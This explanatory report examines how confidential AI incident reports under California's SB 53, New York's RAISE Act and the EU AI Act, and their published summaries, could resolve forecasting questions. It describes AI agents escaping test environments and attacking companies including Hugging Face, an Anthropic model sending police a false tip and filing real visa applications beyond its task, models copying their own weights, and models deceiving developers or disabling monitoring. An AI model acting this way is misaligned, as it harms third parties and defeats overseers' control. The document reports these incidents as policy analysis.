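# Confidential AI incident reports to regulators and their published summaries as sources for resolving forecasts

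## Resolution sources and the path from an incident to a published figure

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to a public authority, which keeps the reports confidential. The authorities in California and New York must also produce anonymized, aggregated summaries each year, starting on 1 January 2027 in California and a year later in New York. Forecasters have few agreed records of harm from AI that they can use to check their predictions, and these summaries might provide one. How well they would work depends partly on how forecasting platforms resolve questions and partly on how many incidents never reach the published figures.

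### How a forecasting question gets its answer

A forecasting question is a question about the future that will later have a definite answer. "Will X happen by 31 December 2027?" calls for a probability, and "How many X will there be in 2027?" calls for a probability distribution over the possible numbers. On Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people, staff settle (or "resolve") each question once the answer is clear, and the forecasters then receive their points. In one worked example from the platform's rules, a question runs for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster who stayed at 80% throughout earns 70 points on the platform's baseline score, and one who stayed at 20% for four of the days loses 68. If staff had resolved the question No, the first forecaster would have lost points and the second would have gained them.

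A question's resolution criteria are the written rules for which facts make it resolve Yes, No or to a particular number. Metaculus calls them "akin to a legal contract", and its staff follow the text as written wherever they can. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, they are forecasting different events, and one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* therefore ask question writers to leave little room for discretion, and include political scientist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria had been met. One question that does poorly on this test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" A clairvoyant who could watch every AI system still couldn't answer it, because the question gives no way to tell a goal the creators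 supplied from one they didn't.

Most criteria also name a resolution source, the document or body that decides the answer. Metaculus prefers numbers that a reliable public source publishes regularly, and it rejects most questions that would take staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve. A source can either determine the answer or estimate it, and Metaculus gives an example of each. "How many electoral votes will the Democrat win, according to the Electoral College?" is about what the College does, so the College cannot be wrong. A question on the American death toll from COVID-19 in 2021, with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as its source, is about the deaths themselves, and the agency's count is an estimate because nobody observes the true number directly. Metaculus admits that it is often unclear which kind of question the author intended.

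That ambiguity could cause serious problems for forecasts about AI incidents, because the number of critical safety incidents in California's first summary may be quite different from the number that happen. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the contract resolved No because the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm the launch, and it never did.

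### Late, vague and missing sources

The missile contract resolves No by default because Yes requires confirmation. Metaculus accepts some questions that lean this way, such as those with a high burden of proof or evidence that someone would have to search for, as long as there is a clear mechanism for both Yes and No. It objects to questions with no mechanism for No. For example, "Will a developer conceal an incident from regulators in 2027?" would resolve Yes if a concealment came to light, but nobody could establish that none had taken place. Realistically, the question would either resolve Yes or not resolve at all, and a forecaster who notices this will raise their probability whatever they believe about developers.

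If a source is merely late, those who resolve the question can wait. The resolution date on a Metaculus question is often only a guess, and resolvers need not meet it unless the criteria call for an answer on that date from the best information available. Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on outcomes, can be stricter about waiting for the official source. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, which appears to be unofficial, voters deciding how many executive orders a president had issued insisted on waiting for the formal entries in the Federal Register, even though the White House website often had an accurate count sooner. Waiting was safe because the Register was certain to publish the entries. It is riskier to wait for a new report from a state office that has never produced one, because the report may never appear.

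A vague source is harder to deal with. If a question asks for a number and the summary gives only "a small number of incidents", staff may find a reading that plainly fits the criteria. If they can't, the question may close without an answer. The platform advises imagining such cases beforehand and writing down what happens in each.

If Metaculus staff judge a question's source defunct, obsolete or inadequate, they try to replace it with a functional equivalent unless the question says otherwise. Question writers can prevent this, for example by specifying that the question tracks one body's publications regardless of anyone else's. Substitution works tolerably for an unemployment rate, because other bodies publish something close. It would work badly for confidential incident reports, because outsiders can't see the reports to make their own count, and a tally of incidents in newspapers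 would measure something else.

The last option is annulment, which closes a question without an answer so that no forecast on it earns or loses points. Since April 2023 Metaculus has used two labels for this. "Ambiguous" applies when the facts are unclear, including when the available material does not answer the question or the expected data source is gone. "Annulled" applies when the facts are clear but the question is flawed, often because its author wrongly assumed something, such as that an organisation would release information or keep its method unchanged. A summary that never appears could plausibly fall under either label. Metaculus scores neither, so "annulment" here covers both. Under its competition rules, Metaculus has sole discretion over the final decision on every question, so even careful criteria leave some risk.

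### Why an official count appeals

News coverage is a poor way to count AI incidents. In September, CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported "several" incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke away from testing environments and carried out cyberattacks on other companies and websites. Two months later, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported "dozens". The difference may come from new or newly discovered incidents, a looser definition of an incident, or both, and a forecaster has no way to tell how much each contributed.

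In the findings that open *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature also concludes that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently in their own disclosures, and that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting. One office applying one statutory definition would give forecasters a consistent count, though not a complete one.

Forecasters also have reason to want a regular series because a single yes-or-no outcome reveals very little about their accuracy. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, it takes roughly 80 independent questions to show clearly that a forecaster who said 70% was more accurate than one who said 60% (the gap of ten percentage points is then about two standard errors). A figure published every year under the same definition lets question writers ask comparable questions repeatedly. Two states publishing once a year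 each will supply these questions slowly, and forecasts on several questions about the same summary will tend to be right or wrong together.

There is no national US figure to use instead. In September 2026, Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* noted that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, which leaves only reporting requirements under state or foreign law.

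### The three laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025, and its duties began on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large frontier developers and have extra duties. Frontier developers must report what the Act calls "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must also give the public a way to report them.

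New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, uses the same two thresholds and the same term. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text, developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). The Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

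Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model can therefore be covered by the European duty but by neither state law. Providers must report what the Act calls serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Article 73 contains a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and the Commission's draft guidance on that duty (European Commission, 2025) does not cover Article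 55 reports. A question that mentions only "serious incidents under the AI Act" could therefore refer to either duty.

### Six stages between an event and a number

For an event to appear in a published figure, it has to occur, the developer has to discover it, judge it reportable and report it, and the authority has to review the report and publish something. California's law is the most useful to follow through these stages because its summary comes out first.

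Some incidents don't have to be reported because the law doesn't cover the model or the company. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require reports about models below the computing threshold, so serious harm from a smaller model may not appear in the state's figures.

Next, the developer has to discover the incident, since an event that nobody notices is not reported. California's reporting deadline runs from the day of discovery. Discovery matters most for one kind of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, because better deception makes a report less likely.

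The developer then has to judge whether the event meets the statutory definition, and many alarming events may not. CalMatters describes the bar as high, limited to deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". That fairly describes every category except deception, which requires no injury. When an AI agent escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's systems, the loss of control is a critical safety incident under the Act only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer might still have to report the break-in on other grounds, and would have to decide for itself whether, for example, the agent's conduct amounted to deception that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 sought recommendations for widening the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the attack on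 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Random Lengths News reported that the resulting proposals, which he released on 18 November, include expanded incident reporting. They are not law, but if the Legislature adopts them, the yearly figure will count different things, and a question written on the old definition could be annulled.

A developer may recognise a reportable incident and still not report it. For a large frontier developer, failure to report carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just qualifies as large, and only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section doesn't mention them. An incident could also legally go unreported to Cal OES, because the Act lets the office designate federal reporting rules as an adequate substitute,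 and a developer that follows them need not send California a copy. New York's law has the same arrangement but requires the copy. No federal reporting law is in force, so this is more a possible gap in later years than a current one.

The law requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers but only allows it to review those from members of the public. Each summary covers the incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous one. An incident that a developer missed or hid can therefore still be included if a member of the public reports it, but only if the office chooses to review that report. A developer's report still awaiting review at the cutoff for one summary will move to the following year's.

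Before publishing its summary, Cal OES anonymizes and aggregates the information it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, so an incident that passed every earlier stage can still be missing from the summary. Developers that redact their own published safety documents under SB 53 must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. SB 53 doesn't require this of Cal OES, which can omit an incident without disclosing that it has done so.

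## What developers must report and to whom

Each law sets its own reportable events, deadline and recipient, so a developer may have to report an event in Europe that it need not report in California. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may be one such event. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, while California officials said it fell below the state's threshold. Forecasting questions about official incident counts are most likely to involve four reporting duties.

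| Duty | Who receives the report | What triggers it | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Cal OES | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | DFS office | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that sign the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 |
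| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authorities | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2 to 15 days | In practice, probably December 2027 |

### What counts in California

The California Legislature put four kinds of event under the heading "critical safety incident":

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury". Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a working copy of the model.
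- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
- Deception by a frontier model "to subvert the controls or monitoring" that its developer has in place. The model must deceive the developer itself, outside any evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

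The categories for stolen weights and loss of control both require an injury, though one injured person is enough. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody got hurt, the theft itself wouldn't be a critical safety incident. Forecasters therefore can't use California's figure to learn how often frontier models are stolen.

Catastrophic risk has a much higher threshold. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human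 did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that was already public in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

It isn't clear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk has "materialized". Suppose a model acting without oversight launches a cyberattack that could have caused $2 billion in damage, but defenders stop it after $3 million. On a narrow reading, the risk never materialized because the damage stayed far below $1 billion, while on a broad reading it materialized in a smaller form and caused the $3 million in harm. The narrow reading seems more natural and is consistent with the officials' view of the Hugging Face attack, though they could have reached that view on other grounds. If developers disagree, the state's figure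 will mix the two readings.

Question writers also shouldn't rely on press summaries of the definition. In September, CalMatters described catastrophic risk as covering incidents that kill at least 50 people, involve chemical or biological weapons, or cause theft or damage worth over $1 billion. In November, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* described a single event capable of killing more than 50 people or of causing $1 billion in theft or property damage. A cyberattack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet the statutory threshold but fit neither description. Under the statute, help with a biological weapon counts only if it could contribute to harm on the same scale.

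*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that an event can be reportable under the deception category before anyone is harmed. This category also leaves the most to the developer's judgement. Two companies could catch their models disabling a monitoring tool in the same way, and one might conclude that this materially increased catastrophic risk while the other attributed it to a quirk of training. A rise in the number of reported incidents could therefore reflect a change in how one company's lawyers read the clause.

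"Loss of control" is also vague, since it isn't one of the twelve terms the Act defines. If an AI agent ignores its instructions and deletes a hospital's records, and a patient dies as a result, a developer could call the event a loss of control or an ordinary malfunction. It would be reportable under that category only if the developer called it a loss of control.

All four categories apply to frontier models, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. The law also encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models, although no event involving only a smaller model can strictly qualify as one. Cal OES could include these voluntary reports in its figure or leave them out. They may matter more as smaller models improve. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how University of Toronto researchers showed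 in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If someone released such a worm and it caused real damage, California's count might not include it.

### Deadlines and the contents of a report

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be a police force or public safety agency and does not have to be Cal OES.

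The most urgent incidents may therefore go first to an agency with no duty to publish anything about them. Whether developers must also report them to Cal OES depends on how the two deadlines interact. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* presents the deadlines as alternatives, with a report to Cal OES in 15 days "or" to an appropriate authority in 24 hours. In the statute, the 15-day duty covers "any critical safety incident" but is "subject to" the 24-hour rule. Since a developer can easily do both, the statute probably requires both. If developers treat the deadlines as alternatives, the most serious incidents could be missing from the state's figure.

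Neither deadline limits how long an incident can go unnoticed. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip, which Anthropic detected in late September and disclosed to the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The tip wouldn't have been a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt, but a reportable incident could go undetected for just as long. A developer could discover one after two months, report it 15 days later, and still comply with the law.

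Cal OES must provide a way to submit reports that includes at least the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces the full section. The office could ask for more, but the law doesn't specifically require a developer to name the model, count the people harmed or explain the cause. Cal OES should be able to sort incidents by category, using the stated reasons, and by whether they involved internal use. A forecasting question about the number of people injured would depend on details that a developer may not have put in its description.

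Fifteen days is often too short to find out what went wrong. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report but doesn't have to, so if an investigation shows that a reported loss of control was a human operator's mistake, the original report can stay uncorrected. If the developer does amend it, there are two documents about one incident. A forecasting question should therefore ask about incidents, which the state must summarize, rather than reports.

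### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers also have to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally, for example to write code or run experiments. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The summaries cover possible harms, whether or not an incident has occurred.

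*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, links to a single portal for confidentially submitting both critical safety incident reports and internal-use summaries. If five large developers followed the default schedule and each had a new assessment every quarter, Cal OES would receive 20 summaries a year even if no incident occurred. "How many reports will Cal OES receive under SB 53 in 2027?" is therefore a poor question, because the total could consist almost entirely of routine summaries.

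While these summaries stay confidential, outsiders can't compare their predictions with any increase in incidents linked to internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers could reuse the summaries for public disclosures, with sensitive parts redacted, which would take less work than writing new documents. It also cautions that such reports may be difficult to verify.

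### New York's 72 hours

New York's reports must contain the same four items as California's. The main difference is the deadline. According to IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

The second trigger, reasonable belief, makes it harder to delay a report by delaying a decision. If engineers find convincing evidence of a reportable incident at 9 am on 1 March 2027 and the company's safety committee formally confirms it on 8 March, the report is due at 9 am on 4 March. If only the formal determination counted, it would be due on 11 March. Letting developers choose the later trigger would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless, because people usually come to believe something before they formally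 determine it.

California's law uses only the word "discovering". If that means finding the evidence, the report on the same incident is due at Cal OES by 16 March. If it means recognising that the event meets the definition, the report is due by 23 March. Either way, the incident should enter both states' records, but near the end of a year the gap between deadlines could put it in different years' figures.

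New York also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. A large frontier developer that fails to report in New York faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. A developer that has been caught once therefore has somewhat more reason to report in New York. The state also has more say over the internal-use summaries, because a large developer that wants a schedule other than every three months needs the DFS office to agree to it.

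Illinois has a similar law, as CalMatters noted in September. That law, Senate Bill 315, may differ from SB 53 in its recipient, deadline or start date. New York's law follows California's closely in most places, but its deadline is one-fifth as long, so questions about Illinois should take these details from the bill itself.

### The two European routes

The EU's "serious incident" is much broader than the American term. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single case of serious illness can qualify, and so can unlawful discrimination that injures nobody. The definition has no equivalent of the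 $1 billion threshold. Europe's total should therefore be higher than California's even if every company reported perfectly, so a forecaster can't use the ratio between them to judge which regulator is more thorough.

Article 55 gives no number of days. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay". The deadlines come from the safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that providers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send an initial report within a period that depends on the harm, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved:

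- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

Under the Code, a company whose model copies its own weights to an outside server must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. In California, if the copying injures nobody, it could be reportable only under the deception category, which requires proof of deceptive techniques and increased catastrophic risk.

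While an incident remains unresolved, signatories update their report at least every four weeks, and they send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident that takes three months to resolve could therefore produce an initial report, several updates and a final report. The Code also lets signatories include similar incidents that occur within the reporting period in their report on the first one. The number of reports to the AI Office could therefore be well above or well below the number of incidents. Providers that haven't signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, but without these fixed deadlines.

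Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The deadline is usually 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. National authorities will probably receive few Article 73 reports before December 2027.

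Once both routes are active, one event could produce two reports. If a company sells a hiring tool built on another company's general-purpose model, and the tool unlawfully rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, the seller may have to report it to a national authority and the model's provider may have to report it to the AI Office. Adding the two sets of reports together would count that event twice.

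### Reports from the public

New York, like California, lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and its office can also choose whether to review their reports. People outside the developer who discover incidents are the most likely to use this option. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. A company breached by an AI agent could file a report even if the agent's developer had decided that the event didn't qualify. However, outsiders often can't tell which model was responsible, whether its training passed 10^26 operations, or whether the developer was using it internally. Some public reports will therefore be wrong about whether the incident qualifies, and the office would have to ask the developer or rely on its own judgement.

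The office also decides how many public reports to examine, so its workload can affect the count. If Cal OES reviewed three developer reports and nine public ones in a year, each describing a separate incident, it would count 12 incidents. It would count only three if it reviewed just the developer reports, even though the same incidents had occurred. Neither state's law requires the summary to say who reported each incident or specifies how to treat several reports of the same event. If an agent breaks into four companies and each files a report, the office could record one incident or four.

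A combined figure can't resolve a question about how many incidents *developers* reported. The question has to count what the state counts, which is incidents the office has reviewed, whoever reported them.

### When a federal report can replace a state one

Both states allow their offices to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. In California, Cal OES must first adopt a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and sets reporting standards substantially equivalent to SB 53's or stricter. A developer can then declare to Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard. After that, it meets the state's reporting duty to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and failing to meet the federal standard violates state law. The developer can withdraw its declaration, and Cal OES must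 revoke the regulation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

The federal document needn't require any report to California, so the state's figure could fall sharply if several large developers switched to the federal route, even if the number of incidents stayed the same or rose. Forecasters could see that the route had opened, because the regulation would be public. But the Act doesn't require Cal OES to publish which developers have taken it, so forecasters couldn't tell how much of a fall was due to switching.

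Guidance documents qualify as well as laws, so this could happen without an act of Congress. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, the task force assigned Emil Michael, Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a reporting process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents, including channels for sharing incident information with the three agencies.

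The voluntary practices would be an awkward substitute for SB 53. They cover "super intelligence control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice version of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. That looks like a control incident, but it injured nobody and falls well short of California's threshold.

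The federal definition is narrower in other respects. It excludes cases caused primarily by someone else's malicious instructions, such as a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material that the model reads. It would also miss a person stealing a model's weights or getting a model's help to build a weapon, either of which could lead to a critical safety incident under California's definition. Cal OES would have to decide whether a standard that is stricter about runaway agents but doesn't address human misuse is "substantially equivalent". That seems doubtful for the October practices alone. A process designed by Michael's team might come closer, since Hoefer says the task force is also looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

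New York's version of the route should distort its count less. A developer that relies on a federal standard there must send the DFS office copies of any incident reports the standard requires, at the same time as it sends them to federal authorities. If both states accepted the same federal rule, New York's record could stay nearly complete while California's shrank. The copying requirement may have a gap, though, because a voluntary document may not require any reports.

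### Proposals to widen reporting

California's reporting rules may change soon. The executive order that Governor Newsom issued in September 2026 led to a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) names the experts as Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

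The report recommends expanding the range of safety incidents that companies report to government and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' November article. That would make California's deadline shorter than New York's. The expansion would affect incident counts more than the deadline would. The current definition excludes most of the recent hackings because nobody was injured. If the new definition dropped the injury requirement, the annual count could rise from a handful to dozens with no change in how AI systems behave. The shorter deadline would mostly affect the quality of incident reports, because those written after two days will contain more guesses and need amending more often than those written after 15.

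The report also proposes letting the state order a developer to halt a dangerous model. Cal OES would have to investigate after each order and identify lessons, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency. Shutdown orders could be easier to forecast than incidents, because each would be a dated official act that developers could challenge in court.

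None of this is binding without legislation. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. An urgency bill could apply immediately but needs a two-thirds vote. Unless legislators pass an urgency bill, incidents during 2027 should still fall under the existing definition. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in Congress, has pledged to introduce AI safety regulation there. If it passed and required incident reports, Cal OES could accept the federal rule in place of its own.

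GovAI recommends that reporting regimes also cover near-misses, as Hoefer notes, and that governments find ways to encourage candid, early reports. The October federal practices already include a category for events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Near-misses are useful because they outnumber accidents, so patterns show up sooner. Their total would be difficult to forecast because it depends heavily on how hard companies look for them. A developer that improved its monitoring could report five times as many near-misses as the year before even as its models became safer.

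More reports would also increase the importance of triage, which means deciding which reports to examine first and how closely. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list triage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also argue that the state will need to ensure that it receives enough information on serious incidents. Michael Chen, a coauthor, has since moved to Cal OES.

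Triage affects the published figure because the annual summary covers incidents that the office has *reviewed*, and SB 53 doesn't define a review. If checking that a form is complete counts, almost every developer report will enter the next summary. If a review means an investigation with follow-up questions to the company, a small team might finish only the most serious cases in time. Triage could also affect which incidents appear, because an office that starts with the clearest and most serious cases would leave the ambiguous ones for later. Deception by a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone is likely to be among the most ambiguous.

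## What each regulator must publish

California and New York both require an annual report on the incidents the authority has reviewed, but neither requires the report to contain a number. A separate California law on reports to the Legislature requires that state's report to be posted online. New York's Act has no equivalent requirement, and the article of the EU AI Act on general-purpose models with systemic risk doesn't require the AI Office to publish anything about the incidents companies report to it.

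### What California's clause leaves open

Section 22757.13(g) of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires Cal OES to "produce" an annual report beginning on 1 January 2027. The report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents Cal OES has reviewed since the preceding report, and Cal OES must send it to the Legislature and the Governor.

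The clause doesn't contain the word "publish", although the same Act requires large frontier developers to "clearly and conspicuously publish" their safety frameworks on their websites. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that September, describes Cal OES submitting the annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, and doesn't mention the public. If the clause stood alone, Cal OES could argue that sending the report to those two recipients was enough.

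The clause also does not define "aggregated information". Suppose Cal OES reviewed seven incidents in 2026. It could report that there were seven, five involving deception and two involving loss of control, or only that most involved deception and several arose from internal use. Both versions would be anonymized and aggregated, but only the first could resolve a question about the number of incidents.

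There are good reasons to expect Cal OES to publish a total number of incidents. The state's form already collects the information needed to count and sort them, so a total would take little effort. It would also suit the law's purpose. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad policies but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The Act is supposed to produce evidence for later decisions, and a summary without numbers would give legislators little of it.

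Cal OES doesn't seem to have committed to a format for its annual summary. In May 2026, its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explained how to submit reports but didn't mention the summary. The summary still seems more likely than not to include a total, but a breakdown by category is less certain. The first summary will probably matter more than later ones, because officials who write a similar document every year tend to start from the last one.

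The clause also doesn't address a year without incidents. This could easily happen in 2026, since California officials judged that even the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. The duty to produce a report has no exception for such years, so Cal OES should write one stating that it reviewed no incidents. If an official instead concluded that there was nothing to report on, forecasters couldn't tell from the missing report whether Cal OES had reviewed no incidents or had not finished writing.

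The period each report covers is also uncertain. The first has no "preceding report", so it presumably covers everything Cal OES has reviewed since the duties began on 1 January 2026. The clause sets no cutoff date for either report. If Cal OES stopped counting at the end of October 2026 to leave time for drafting, and next at the end of December 2027, the first report would cover ten months and the second fourteen. At a steady rate of one incident a month, the reported count would rise 40%, from ten to fourteen.

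Legislators could settle these points by amending the clause. According to CalMatters' summary, the recommendations Governor Newsom released in November would expand reporting "to government agencies", which would give more information to Cal OES but not necessarily to the public. Neither that summary nor the list of proposals in the governor's announcement mentions the annual report.

### What Cal OES must leave out

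The Act bans Cal OES from including information that "would compromise" the interests it protects, such as trade secrets and public safety, or that another law prohibits it from disclosing. Cal OES can't publish such information even if it thinks the public interest outweighs the risk. But "would" sets a fairly high bar, and a total alone will rarely compromise anything. Counts for smaller categories are more likely to. If the summary listed one incident in which someone stole model weights and a person was injured, the thief could learn that the developer had discovered the theft. Cal OES could reasonably drop that category and keep the total, or leave the incident out of both.

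Officials may receive more than the public does, because a separate subdivision lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send the incident reports themselves to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the same kinds of risk, but they may still send the reports. A state senator could therefore say at a hearing that there had been nine incidents while the annual report gave seven, and both figures could be right. In that case, a question that relies on "California officials" as its source would have two answers.

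The annual report also needn't cover the summaries of internal-use risk that large frontier developers send to Cal OES, because the clause on the report mentions only critical safety incidents. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers disclose those risk assessments publicly, but according to the committee's analysis, legislators replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries. Cal OES could perhaps mention the summaries in its report anyway, but it has little reason to, since it must limit access to them to staff with a specific need to know.

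### The law that puts the report online

Cal OES must send its report to the Legislature "pursuant to Section 9795" of the Government Code. Section 9795 is a general rule about the reports that state and local agencies owe to legislators, and it turns a duty to report to the Legislature into a duty to publish. Public.Law's *Government Code section 9795* gives the current text. The procedure is as follows:

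1. The agency files the report electronically with three officials: the Legislative Counsel, who is the Legislature's lawyer, and the chief administrative officers of the two houses.
2. It includes a summary of no more than one page, and a state agency also sends that summary to every member.
3. The secretary or clerk of each house records the report's arrival in the house's journal.
4. A state agency posts the report on its own website. The report must also include a web address for downloading it and a telephone number for ordering a paper copy.

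The fourth step determines whether Cal OES has to publish. State agencies already interpret the section as requiring posting. *Bill Analysis* (2023), from the Franchise Tax Board, which collects California's income tax, describes posting as a requirement of existing law. *Reports to the Legislature*, a page from the state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS), cites the 2010 legislation on posting and lists the department's reports by year. Cal OES would depart from established practice if it kept its summary offline.

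The online report should be the same one that legislators receive. The ban on sensitive information applies to the report itself, so Cal OES has no reason to write a fuller version for the Legislature and redact it for the public. Legislators could get further details only under the separate power to share incident reports.

Section 9795 sets no deadline for posting the report, no penalty for failing to post it, and no minimum time it must stay on the website. If the page disappears, a forecasting platform resolving a question several years later could look for the report at the California State Library, which the section describes as "the final repository of public information".

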